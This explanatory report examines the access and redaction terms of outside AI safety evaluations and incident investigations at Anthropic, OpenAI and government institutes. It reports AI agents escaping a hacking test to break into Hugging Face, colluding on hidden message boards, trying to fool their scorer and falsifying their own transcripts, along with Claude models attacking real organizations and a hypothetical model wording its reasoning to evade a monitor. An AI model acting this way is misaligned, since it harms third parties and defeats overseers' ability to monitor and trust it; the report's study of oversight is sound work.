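UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, reports that Anthropic gave the researchers work laptops, office space and access to internal tools. The company also encouraged employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. This access differs greatly from the summer pilot at OpenAI, where the visitors had escorts.

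Reuters' two accounts differ slightly on what METR cannot have. In NDTV's version, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the model) are off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier and shorter version, describes similar categories as grounds for redaction and refers only to "certain" details of architecture. The difference matters because an evaluator who has read a secret can tell the public what it implies without printing it, but may not know that anything is wrong if they never see it.

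Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions that it describes as narrowly defined. METR may explain what kind of material is missing and argue publicly that a redaction was unjustified, provided it does not reveal the withheld information. In spring 2026, by contrast, Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing its review.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Both arrangements give outsiders daily contact with staff and records. But METR, unlike a bank regulator, cannot demand documents or order changes.

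#### How the redactions worked in November

METR soon published a report that tested such terms. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) examines how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

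Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarizes the main conclusions, which were alarming. Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic had redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers could not check whether METR had overlooked one.

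Anthropic said the cuts were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI could add to the danger METR was assessing. It is also very broad, because most evidence about why a company's research is going well could help a competitor.

METR states that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from the report, which is much wider than the categories announced three weeks earlier. The investigation had run for months, so the parties may have begun it under older terms. Or the October categories may be broader in practice than they sounded. Either way, before relying on a company's promise that redactions will be narrow, an evaluator should ask to see the contract's full list of permitted grounds for redaction, with examples.

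METR summarized the redactions at the top of its report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they concealed. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to read it. Outside experts, who could not see that evidence, might have helped to interpret it.

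### OpenAI's agreements of November 16

A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company. OpenAI gave each of them a different task:

- **Apollo Research** would send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control.
- **METR** would look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, had only preliminary agreement.
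- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, would spend six weeks, starting in early December, judging whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behavior.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of AI models, would help monitor and debug training runs.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors could receive, depending on the evaluation. The list includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers responsible.

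Goodfire's work is the least like an outside review. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience", although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. Goodfire's help may well make a model safer, but it should not count as an independent check on OpenAI.

#### Who chooses the questions

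Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions Apollo will investigate: whether training gives models an incentive to subvert controls, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they do so when OpenAI uses them internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind the subversion.

To answer these questions, Apollo will receive code, datasets and records of training runs, including the models' reasoning and the rewards they received. It may also query checkpoints from partway through training. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI limits this access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. The company may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has promised not to withhold information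 merely because it is unfavorable.

That promise gives Apollo a protection that trade secret law does not, but it will be hard to enforce if OpenAI can always cite intellectual property as well.

METR has more freedom within a narrower scope. It may set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns, but only for the selected training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for an alignment assessment. Limiting METR to one run makes the work manageable, and the largest run is a sensible choice. But if METR found no problems in that run, that would be little evidence about the rest of OpenAI's models.

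#### What the reports may contain

Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and another on its remaining questions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot.

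The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are unusually detailed. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other nonpublic information, and may say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It may ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. This solves a common problem with confidential reviews, in which readers never learn what the company refused to show.

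Transluce will get to use at least one model that OpenAI has never released, but it may not publish any results about such models. This is the most damaging restriction in the terms, because Transluce could find that OpenAI's tests miss dangerous behavior in an internal model and be unable to publish that finding.

The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, either directly or after raising them with OpenAI's executives. The committee is independent of the staff who run the models, and its members can at least compare the full text with the public version. But it is part of OpenAI's structure, so the public has to trust it to act on what it reads.

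OpenAI's protocols for all the assessors also provide for conflict disclosures, "cool off periods" and a responsible disclosure period, which gives the company time to respond to a flaw before the public hears about it.

### Whether employees can speak freely

Employees know which records exist and which official answers are incomplete. For years, critics faulted the Senate's study of CIA interrogations for its lack of interviews.

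Apollo may speak only with employees OpenAI has authorized. It can suggest names, and OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak with people not yet authorized. NPR reports that if an unauthorized person contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI has a plausible reason for this rule, since an employee may not know which secrets the contract covers. But an employee who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to do so if the assessors must involve OpenAI first.

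Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the monitoring system was off for part of a training run. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's logs, if it has them. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI to confirm the statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

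The rule prevents some mistakes. Employees can misremember or speak about systems they don't understand, and METR once received an answer from Anthropic that the company later corrected. But asking OpenAI for an attestation reveals what someone said. If only a few authorized people knew the fact, managers could probably work out who had talked. Even independent confirmation sometimes involves the company, because it controls the records.

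Anthropic's approach is better on this point, at least on paper. In 2025 it let METR contact employees privately, and it now encourages them to talk, but encouragement alone doesn't protect them. A contract could forbid the company to ask evaluators who their sources were and to punish anyone who answered in good faith. It could also let evaluators verify a statement by requesting a larger batch of records, so that the request doesn't point to one person.

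### The terms side by side

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Subversion by particular models during agreed periods | Quality of selected internal alignment tests |
| Choice of questions | METR assesses independently | Four questions agreed with OpenAI | Agreed with OpenAI, though Transluce may use some of its own tests |
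| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Authorized employees only; Apollo may suggest names | Researchers OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, as Anthropic describes them; METR may dispute cuts publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information; Transluce may say if cuts mattered |
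| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports; employees' statements need attestation or independent proof | One report, with nothing on unreleased models |
| Duration | Reuters' account gives no end date | Four months | Six weeks |
| Exit | Reuters' account gives no rule | OpenAI's protocols include "cool off periods" | The same protocols apply; a fuller assessment is planned for early 2027 |

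The exit terms need more attention than they have received. Transluce's published list doesn't explain what happens if OpenAI ends the pilot early. A company that dislikes where an investigation is heading might end it rather than argue about redactions later. The evaluator should therefore have the right to announce that the work has stopped, say who stopped it and publish its findings so far, subject to the usual redaction rules.

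### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics objected to the terms almost at once. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but he concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

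Mother Jones objected that OpenAI approves evaluators' staff in many cases and gives each organization different terms. Some variation is reasonable, because a study of training needs different records from a study of tests. It becomes a problem if the company gives the deepest access to the reviewer least likely to criticize it. Different terms also make the four reports hard to compare.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships. The company also said the program supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September.

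The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee, and Apollo calls its pilot a first step toward broader rights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before the pilot, argued for access equivalent to an employee's. It reasoned that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, such as those behind the Hugging Face attack. Apollo's new agreement lets it see models during training, which is part of what it had asked for.

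OpenAI's point about standards is fair, and a short pilot can reveal practical problems before a company opens more of its systems. But Anthropic had given METR much wider access a month earlier, despite the same lack of standards. OpenAI could show that its program is a first step by publishing a date for the next stage and the access it will add.

### A serious flaw with a secret proof

Suppose an evaluator discovers that a company has been rewarding a model whenever an automated monitor raises no alarm, and that the model has learned to word its reasoning so that the monitor misses harmful plans. The proof is the reward formula and a comparison of checkpoints from before and after the company introduced it. The company considers the formula one of its most valuable training secrets.

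What the public could learn depends heavily on which evaluator found the flaw:

- **SecureBio's tier at Anthropic.** The public would learn only what Anthropic approved. A flaw in training would also fall outside SecureBio's present task.
- **Anthropic's middle tier.** The evaluator could publish its conclusion without approval and challenge the redaction of the formula. It might never have seen the formula, however, because evaluators at this level get less information.
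- **METR at Anthropic.** METR could report the flaw and how dangerous it was, say that the finding depended on redacted evidence and dispute the cut. If Anthropic counted the formula as off-limits architecture, METR might have only the model's odd behavior to go on.
- **Apollo at OpenAI.** The flaw fits Apollo's questions about training incentives and detectable reasoning. Apollo could publish the conclusion and explain that OpenAI had removed the proof. If an engineer was its only source, it would also need OpenAI's attestation.
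- **METR at OpenAI.** METR could search for the flaw freely if it arose in the selected training run, but not in another one. OpenAI's period for responsible disclosure could delay the news.
- **Transluce at OpenAI.** If the model was already public, Transluce could report that OpenAI's tests had missed the behavior. If OpenAI used the model only internally, the public would learn nothing about it from Transluce, though the board's committee would receive the full finding.
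- **Goodfire at OpenAI.** OpenAI's researchers would hear first and could fix the flaw. Goodfire has promised to publish findings, but helping those researchers is its main task.

Even in the best of these cases, readers would get a warning from a trusted expert but be unable to check it, as happened with METR's November report. NPR writes that the report raised concern in the field about how close companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own, and prompted calls for regulation, although most of the key evidence was missing. A reputable evaluator can make people take a hidden danger seriously, but the company can still answer that the evaluator misread the evidence, and outsiders won't be able to tell who is right.

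The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on a second reader, such as another evaluator bound to the same secrecy, who could see the formula and say publicly whether it supported the conclusion. The contract should also let the evaluator say how severe the flaw is and whether the company has fixed it, in words the company cannot edit.

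## Investigating an incident when the company controls the evidence

Evaluators can negotiate the terms of a planned assessment before it starts. After an accident, they have less time, and the company whose AI model caused the harm holds most of the evidence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both let METR investigate such cases, but on very different terms.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

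In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Some of its agents (copies of a model working on a task by themselves) got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were trying to steal the answers to their own test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face contacted the FBI and disclosed the attack on July 16, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible.

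### Six days inside OpenAI

On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate. They published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

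The investigators were to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI then invited them back twice, on August 5–6 and August 15–16, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

The return visits changed the result. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and it later supplied about 200 more. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators could not tell how much they were missing. To check, they took a random sample of 100 messages that the agents had left for each other on an improvised message board, and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and at first the investigators could find the matching transcripts for only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the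 transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

OpenAI then provided a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search like one the investigators had proposed. The investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts in all, and estimated that these covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the messages. They learned only on this third visit, after the inquiry had been scheduled to end, that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found such falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts, and every case was a small test.

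Any reviewer who depends on a host to select documents can use this check if they have a second set of records, such as an email log or an index, that the host did not filter in the same way.

#### What the investigators established

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. A search of the transcripts found a few agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but none that did.

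The investigators also corrected the early account of the agents' motive. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, with stealing answers a secondary aim. Hiding the answers better would not stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

#### What the terms kept them from asking

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13. This excluded agents' use of unauthorized message boards during training, which had been going on since May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

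The parties also agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The question was fair, since perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible to complete in the required way, which pushed agents toward cheating. But it also drew attention to a flaw in the test, while the list left out questions about OpenAI's own conduct. The investigators could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, or whether its internal investigation and planned repairs were adequate. They also could not ask how training had produced the behavior, whether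 it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

#### A missing model and an unreliable assistant

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a reasonable precaution with a model that has just attacked another company, but it left the investigators with only transcripts. They could describe what the agents had done but could not run the model again to learn what would have made it stop.

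The other 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already released to the public, and the investigators had to use the same model to read most of the evidence. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, too much for three people to read in six days. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. Sol made mistakes, including leaving a lot of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

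Running a rival's model on the transcripts could have exposed OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. An open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem, though a weaker model might have made more mistakes. Even if a second model had read only some of the transcripts, it could have shown where Sol's account needed checking.

#### What OpenAI could change

OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also cut details of how it had trained and used the internal model. According to a statement on the first page, any other cuts important to the conclusions are marked in the text.

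OpenAI saw six drafts between August 1 and August 21. Its comments led to corrections and to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication, and checking that report's claims was outside the scope of their work.

In a footnote, they also acknowledged that their judgment in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions was affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next accident. Redaction marks would not reveal this influence. They stood by their conclusions, and readers may well believe them but still wonder how a less cautious team would have written the same findings.

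### METR's own standard for an investigation

METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind on July 28, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

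Investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people or colluded, and how much further they might have gone. The investigators would then try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would deal with it.

The inquiry at OpenAI did much of the first job and almost none of the second:

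| What METR's proposal calls for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved, to reproduce the behavior | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | A selected set at first, then nearly complete transcripts for the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
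| Searches of training data for similar behavior | Nothing; the origin of the behavior was out of scope |
| For the deepest studies, retraining without some of the data to see what changes | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, and four weeks from agreement to publication |

METR accepts that a narrower inquiry can come first to give the public basic facts quickly, which is roughly what OpenAI allowed. The danger is that a company will treat this quick inquiry as the whole investigation, since public interest is strongest in the first weeks and the awkward questions about training come later.

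### Anthropic's agreement on four incidents

Soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The company began checking its own hacking tests on July 23, stopped all of them the same day, and had identified three such incidents by the next day. Anthropic says it contacted the three organizations on July 27, and that the two it reached had not noticed anything.

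Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on August 31, announced plans for an independent review by METR. The signed agreement, which Anthropic described on September 9, was broader than OpenAI's. It let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which would let it look for a pattern, and it allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. The first term was eight weeks, extendable by agreement, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary. Anthropic published these terms before METR had reported, so readers will be able to compare the access it promised with the access METR describes.

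The agreement led to a finding before METR published anything. Anthropic's first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other case as serious. A company preparing records for an outsider has to account for what it has, and may notice gaps that its own staff had no reason to look for.

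Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September the company had rerun its models from points in the transcripts, varying the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the signs that its targets were real became clearer, and stopped only when those signs were unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had reasoned toward the answer that let it continue. The company admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's statements.

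These experiments required access to the models, and the investigators at OpenAI did not have access to the model that mattered most. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can dispute its reading of that case without signing an agreement. Anthropic could not find a single cause in the model's training.

METR had not published its results by November 23, when a list of its publications included no report on the Claude incidents. The eight weeks from the announcement had ended on November 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* pointed out that METR's November 5 report on the pace of Anthropic's research was a different project. The investigation may have taken longer than eight weeks, which the agreement allowed. Either party could remove the doubt by announcing an extension and a new target date.

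### How crash investigators deal with manufacturers

Aviation has a much older way to investigate a company that knows more about the evidence than anyone else. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates civil aircraft accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines. It does not regulate those industries, so it can criticize the regulator as well as the manufacturer.

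The board's statute allows its investigators to enter an accident site, inspect related records and facilities, and test parts of the aircraft. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoenas. A manufacturer may object to a demand, but it has no contract that lets it choose the dates and questions.

The board still needs the manufacturer's engineers, because nobody else understands the aircraft as well. It brings them in through the party system. A company or agency whose staff or products were involved can become a party if it supplies useful technical experts. Under an NTSB investigator's direction, these experts help examine wreckage and gather facts, and their employer learns early about any defect that needs fixing. A party cannot send lawyers or insurers as its representatives, or release information about the investigation without permission.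 A party may propose findings in writing, but the board's staff write the analysis and the board's members decide the probable cause.

The investigators at OpenAI also depended on the company's engineers, so that dependence alone doesn't explain the difference between the two systems. The NTSB lets the company help collect facts but keeps control of the questions, the analysis and the final text.

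The board handles trade secrets in a similar way, getting the secret first and considering publication afterward. It may share trade secrets with other agencies for official use, with congressional committees, and with courts under a protective order. It may also disclose them to the public to protect health and safety, but it must first give the owner notice and a chance to comment, unless the delay would be harmful. OpenAI, by contrast, had final say over any nonpublic fact in the report about its agents.

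The law forbids the board to publish cockpit recordings, but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript that it decides are relevant. An AI investigation could protect agents' reasoning the same way, with the investigator publishing only the passages that readers need.

#### Where the comparison fails

A subpoena cannot produce a record that a company never made. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight. Two months later Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told senators that Boeing had still not supplied the names of the employees on the relevant crew and apparently had no record of the work on the panel. Boeing soon provided the names. In June the board stopped sharing investigative information with Boeing because the company had discussed the case with reporters, but Boeing remained a party to the investigation and the board could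 still subpoena it.

The party system creates a conflict of interest, because a manufacturer helping to establish the facts of a crash may expect victims' families to sue it over the same crash. RAND raised this problem in *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a study of the board. Congress has reduced one reason for companies to be defensive by barring the board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages.

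The NTSB's major investigations are also slow, often taking more than a year, whereas the OpenAI report appeared about six weeks after the attack. An AI company may replace the model involved within months, so a report published after a year could be accurate but of little use. The NTSB partly solves this by issuing urgent recommendations before an investigation ends.

No equivalent body exists for AI. Common Dreams quotes two experts who argued that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the attack, and that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. Meanwhile, members of Congress have made their own inquiries. Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*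 reports one, and Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter of September 9 asking OpenAI, among other things, whether it had restricted any information during METR and Redwood's work. The question matters because the investigators could not know about records that nobody mentioned to them, but a letter from one senator cannot compel an answer.

### Does it deserve to be called independent?

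Some critics say the OpenAI inquiry should not be called independent. The company chose the period, agreed on the questions, supplied the computing, edited the text and could decline to invite the investigators back. These critics argue that OpenAI got credit for outside scrutiny while avoiding most of it, and that the word "independent" misled the public. Defenders reply that without the inquiry the public would have had only OpenAI's account, and that the investigators were open about the limits of their work.

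The defenders are right that the report was worth having. Three outsiders corrected the account of the motive, showed that the first set of transcripts was badly incomplete, and found falsified records. OpenAI could have stopped after two days if it had wanted only publicity, but it did more than it first promised. It gave the investigators more data when they showed that they needed it, and much faster computing to read it with.

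That doesn't answer the critics, though, because a report can be useful without being independent. The investigators drew their own conclusions about the agents' behavior but had no permission to draw any about OpenAI's. A headline announcing an "independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack" suggests that they did both. A more accurate, if less impressive, description would be "an outside study of the agents' behavior, on terms set with OpenAI."

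The distinction matters most when a company's report and an outside one appear on the same day, as they did on August 26. The outsiders had not seen the company's account of its safeguards and repairs, but readers may assume that they confirmed it.

### Signs of a constrained inquiry

A reader can detect many of these limits from the published report, usually in the footnotes and the section on methods:

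- The period under review ends while the trouble is still going on. At OpenAI it ended on July 13, although agents were still compromising the company's systems after that date.
- All the questions concern the machine. If none asks who approved the test, which alarms failed or how long managers took to react, the company itself was probably not under investigation.
- Important facts follow the words "the company stated". Wijk and colleagues used this wording for the purpose of the internal model, the reason for the start date and the method of selecting the first transcripts. It is honest, and it tells readers which facts the investigators took on trust.
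- The company selected the evidence, and the investigators do not estimate how much they missed.
- Paraphrases replace quotations at the points where exact wording would matter, such as whether an agent intended to deceive someone.
- The authors describe drafting choices that they made to preserve a relationship.

The number of redactions alone is a poor guide to how much to trust a review, because a heavily redacted review may rest on deeper access than an unredacted one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had made no redactions, but Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, and the reviewers had worked from a single internal document. METR's November report was heavily redacted but drew on far deeper access.

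A report that doesn't describe the terms of the investigation deserves the most suspicion, because readers can't tell whether the investigators found no fault with the company or had agreed not to look for any.

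## Testing by government institutes that cannot compel access

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart are government bodies, but they have no more right than METR to demand an AI model. They test models under agreements that developers can refuse. Their staff can work with classified information and intelligence agencies, which private evaluators normally cannot do. In September 2026 the British institute did not get one of Anthropic's most capable models before launch, and British ministers had to negotiate with Washington to secure access to later ones.

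### How the two institutes began

Britain founded its institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted an international AI safety summit. Developers agreed at the summit to let governments test models before release, but some did not do so. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some models before deployment. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused.

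In 2025 ministers changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. A minister explained in the UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* that the institute would focus on the most serious risks and leave bias and freedom of speech to other programs.

The institute has no statutory power over developers. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records two ministers' answers to parliamentary questions on the subject. In July 2025 Feryal Clark answered a question about compulsory testing by promising AI legislation. That October Kanishka Narayan, by then the AI minister, answered a similar question by calling the testing a "voluntary collaboration" and said the institute had tested more than 30 models.

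The Biden administration created the American body, also in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its main work hardly changed after the first renaming. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that the center still had no permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would grant it.

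The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for the institute, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports.

### What developers have agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American center in 2024 and later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center can evaluate models before and after public release, and developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. By May the center had completed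 more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released.

The word "frequently" describes a usual practice and does not establish a right. NIST's summary includes no minimum testing period, no remedy if a company withholds something, and no promise to publish results. It does include promises of information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of AI "in government", but none of these obviously benefits the public.

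The British institute also receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements. It and its US counterpart agreed early on to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.

Outsiders know even less about the voluntary testing process that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The White House finalized the framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents anyway. Some secrecy about test questions makes sense, but the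 reason for withholding how long a test lasts or who takes part is less clear.

### What a government tester can do that METR cannot

A private evaluator can ask a model how to build a nuclear weapon but may not be able to tell whether the answer is right, because the correct answer is Restricted Data. Cleared government scientists can check it. They may also know which methods a hostile state has tried, and therefore which answers would help it.

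National security experts from across the US government take part in the American center's evaluations and give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. When the center set up the taskforce in 2024, its members included the NSA, the Energy Department and several of the department's national laboratories. British ministers told Parliament in March 2026 that the British institute works with "the national security community", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, described the American center's national security expertise as a complement to the company's own testing.

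Company secrets also have more legal protection when government officials hold them. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act applies to the center's employees as it does to FDA's. Britain's freedom of information law has exemptions for trade secrets and for information given to the government in confidence. The American center is also looking for technical ways to reduce the risk of disclosure. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the center began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, in March on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

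A government institute can also take a warning straight to people with power. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 29, and he had the letter published the next day. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the letter briefed him on the growing risks. Burnham then asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He had to ask because the institute, though part of government, had no power over them.

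### What official status does not give them

Neither institute can demand a model, hold up its release or make a developer answer questions. The European Commission has compulsory powers over the providers of such models, but Britain and the United States have given their institutes none. The institutes also have no general duty to publish. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the American center had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In November the Associated Press found that the center still wasn't publishing its research.

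The American government has other ways to put pressure on developers. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes how the government forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. A developer that deals with the center knows what the rest of the government can do to it, so its cooperation may not be fully voluntary. But officials apply this pressure for their own aims, and it does not give a tester the right to see any particular file.

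Legislators can also have trouble questioning the testers. In a letter titled *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), the chair of that House of Commons committee, complains that the British institute did not confirm a requested meeting for almost two months, then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra

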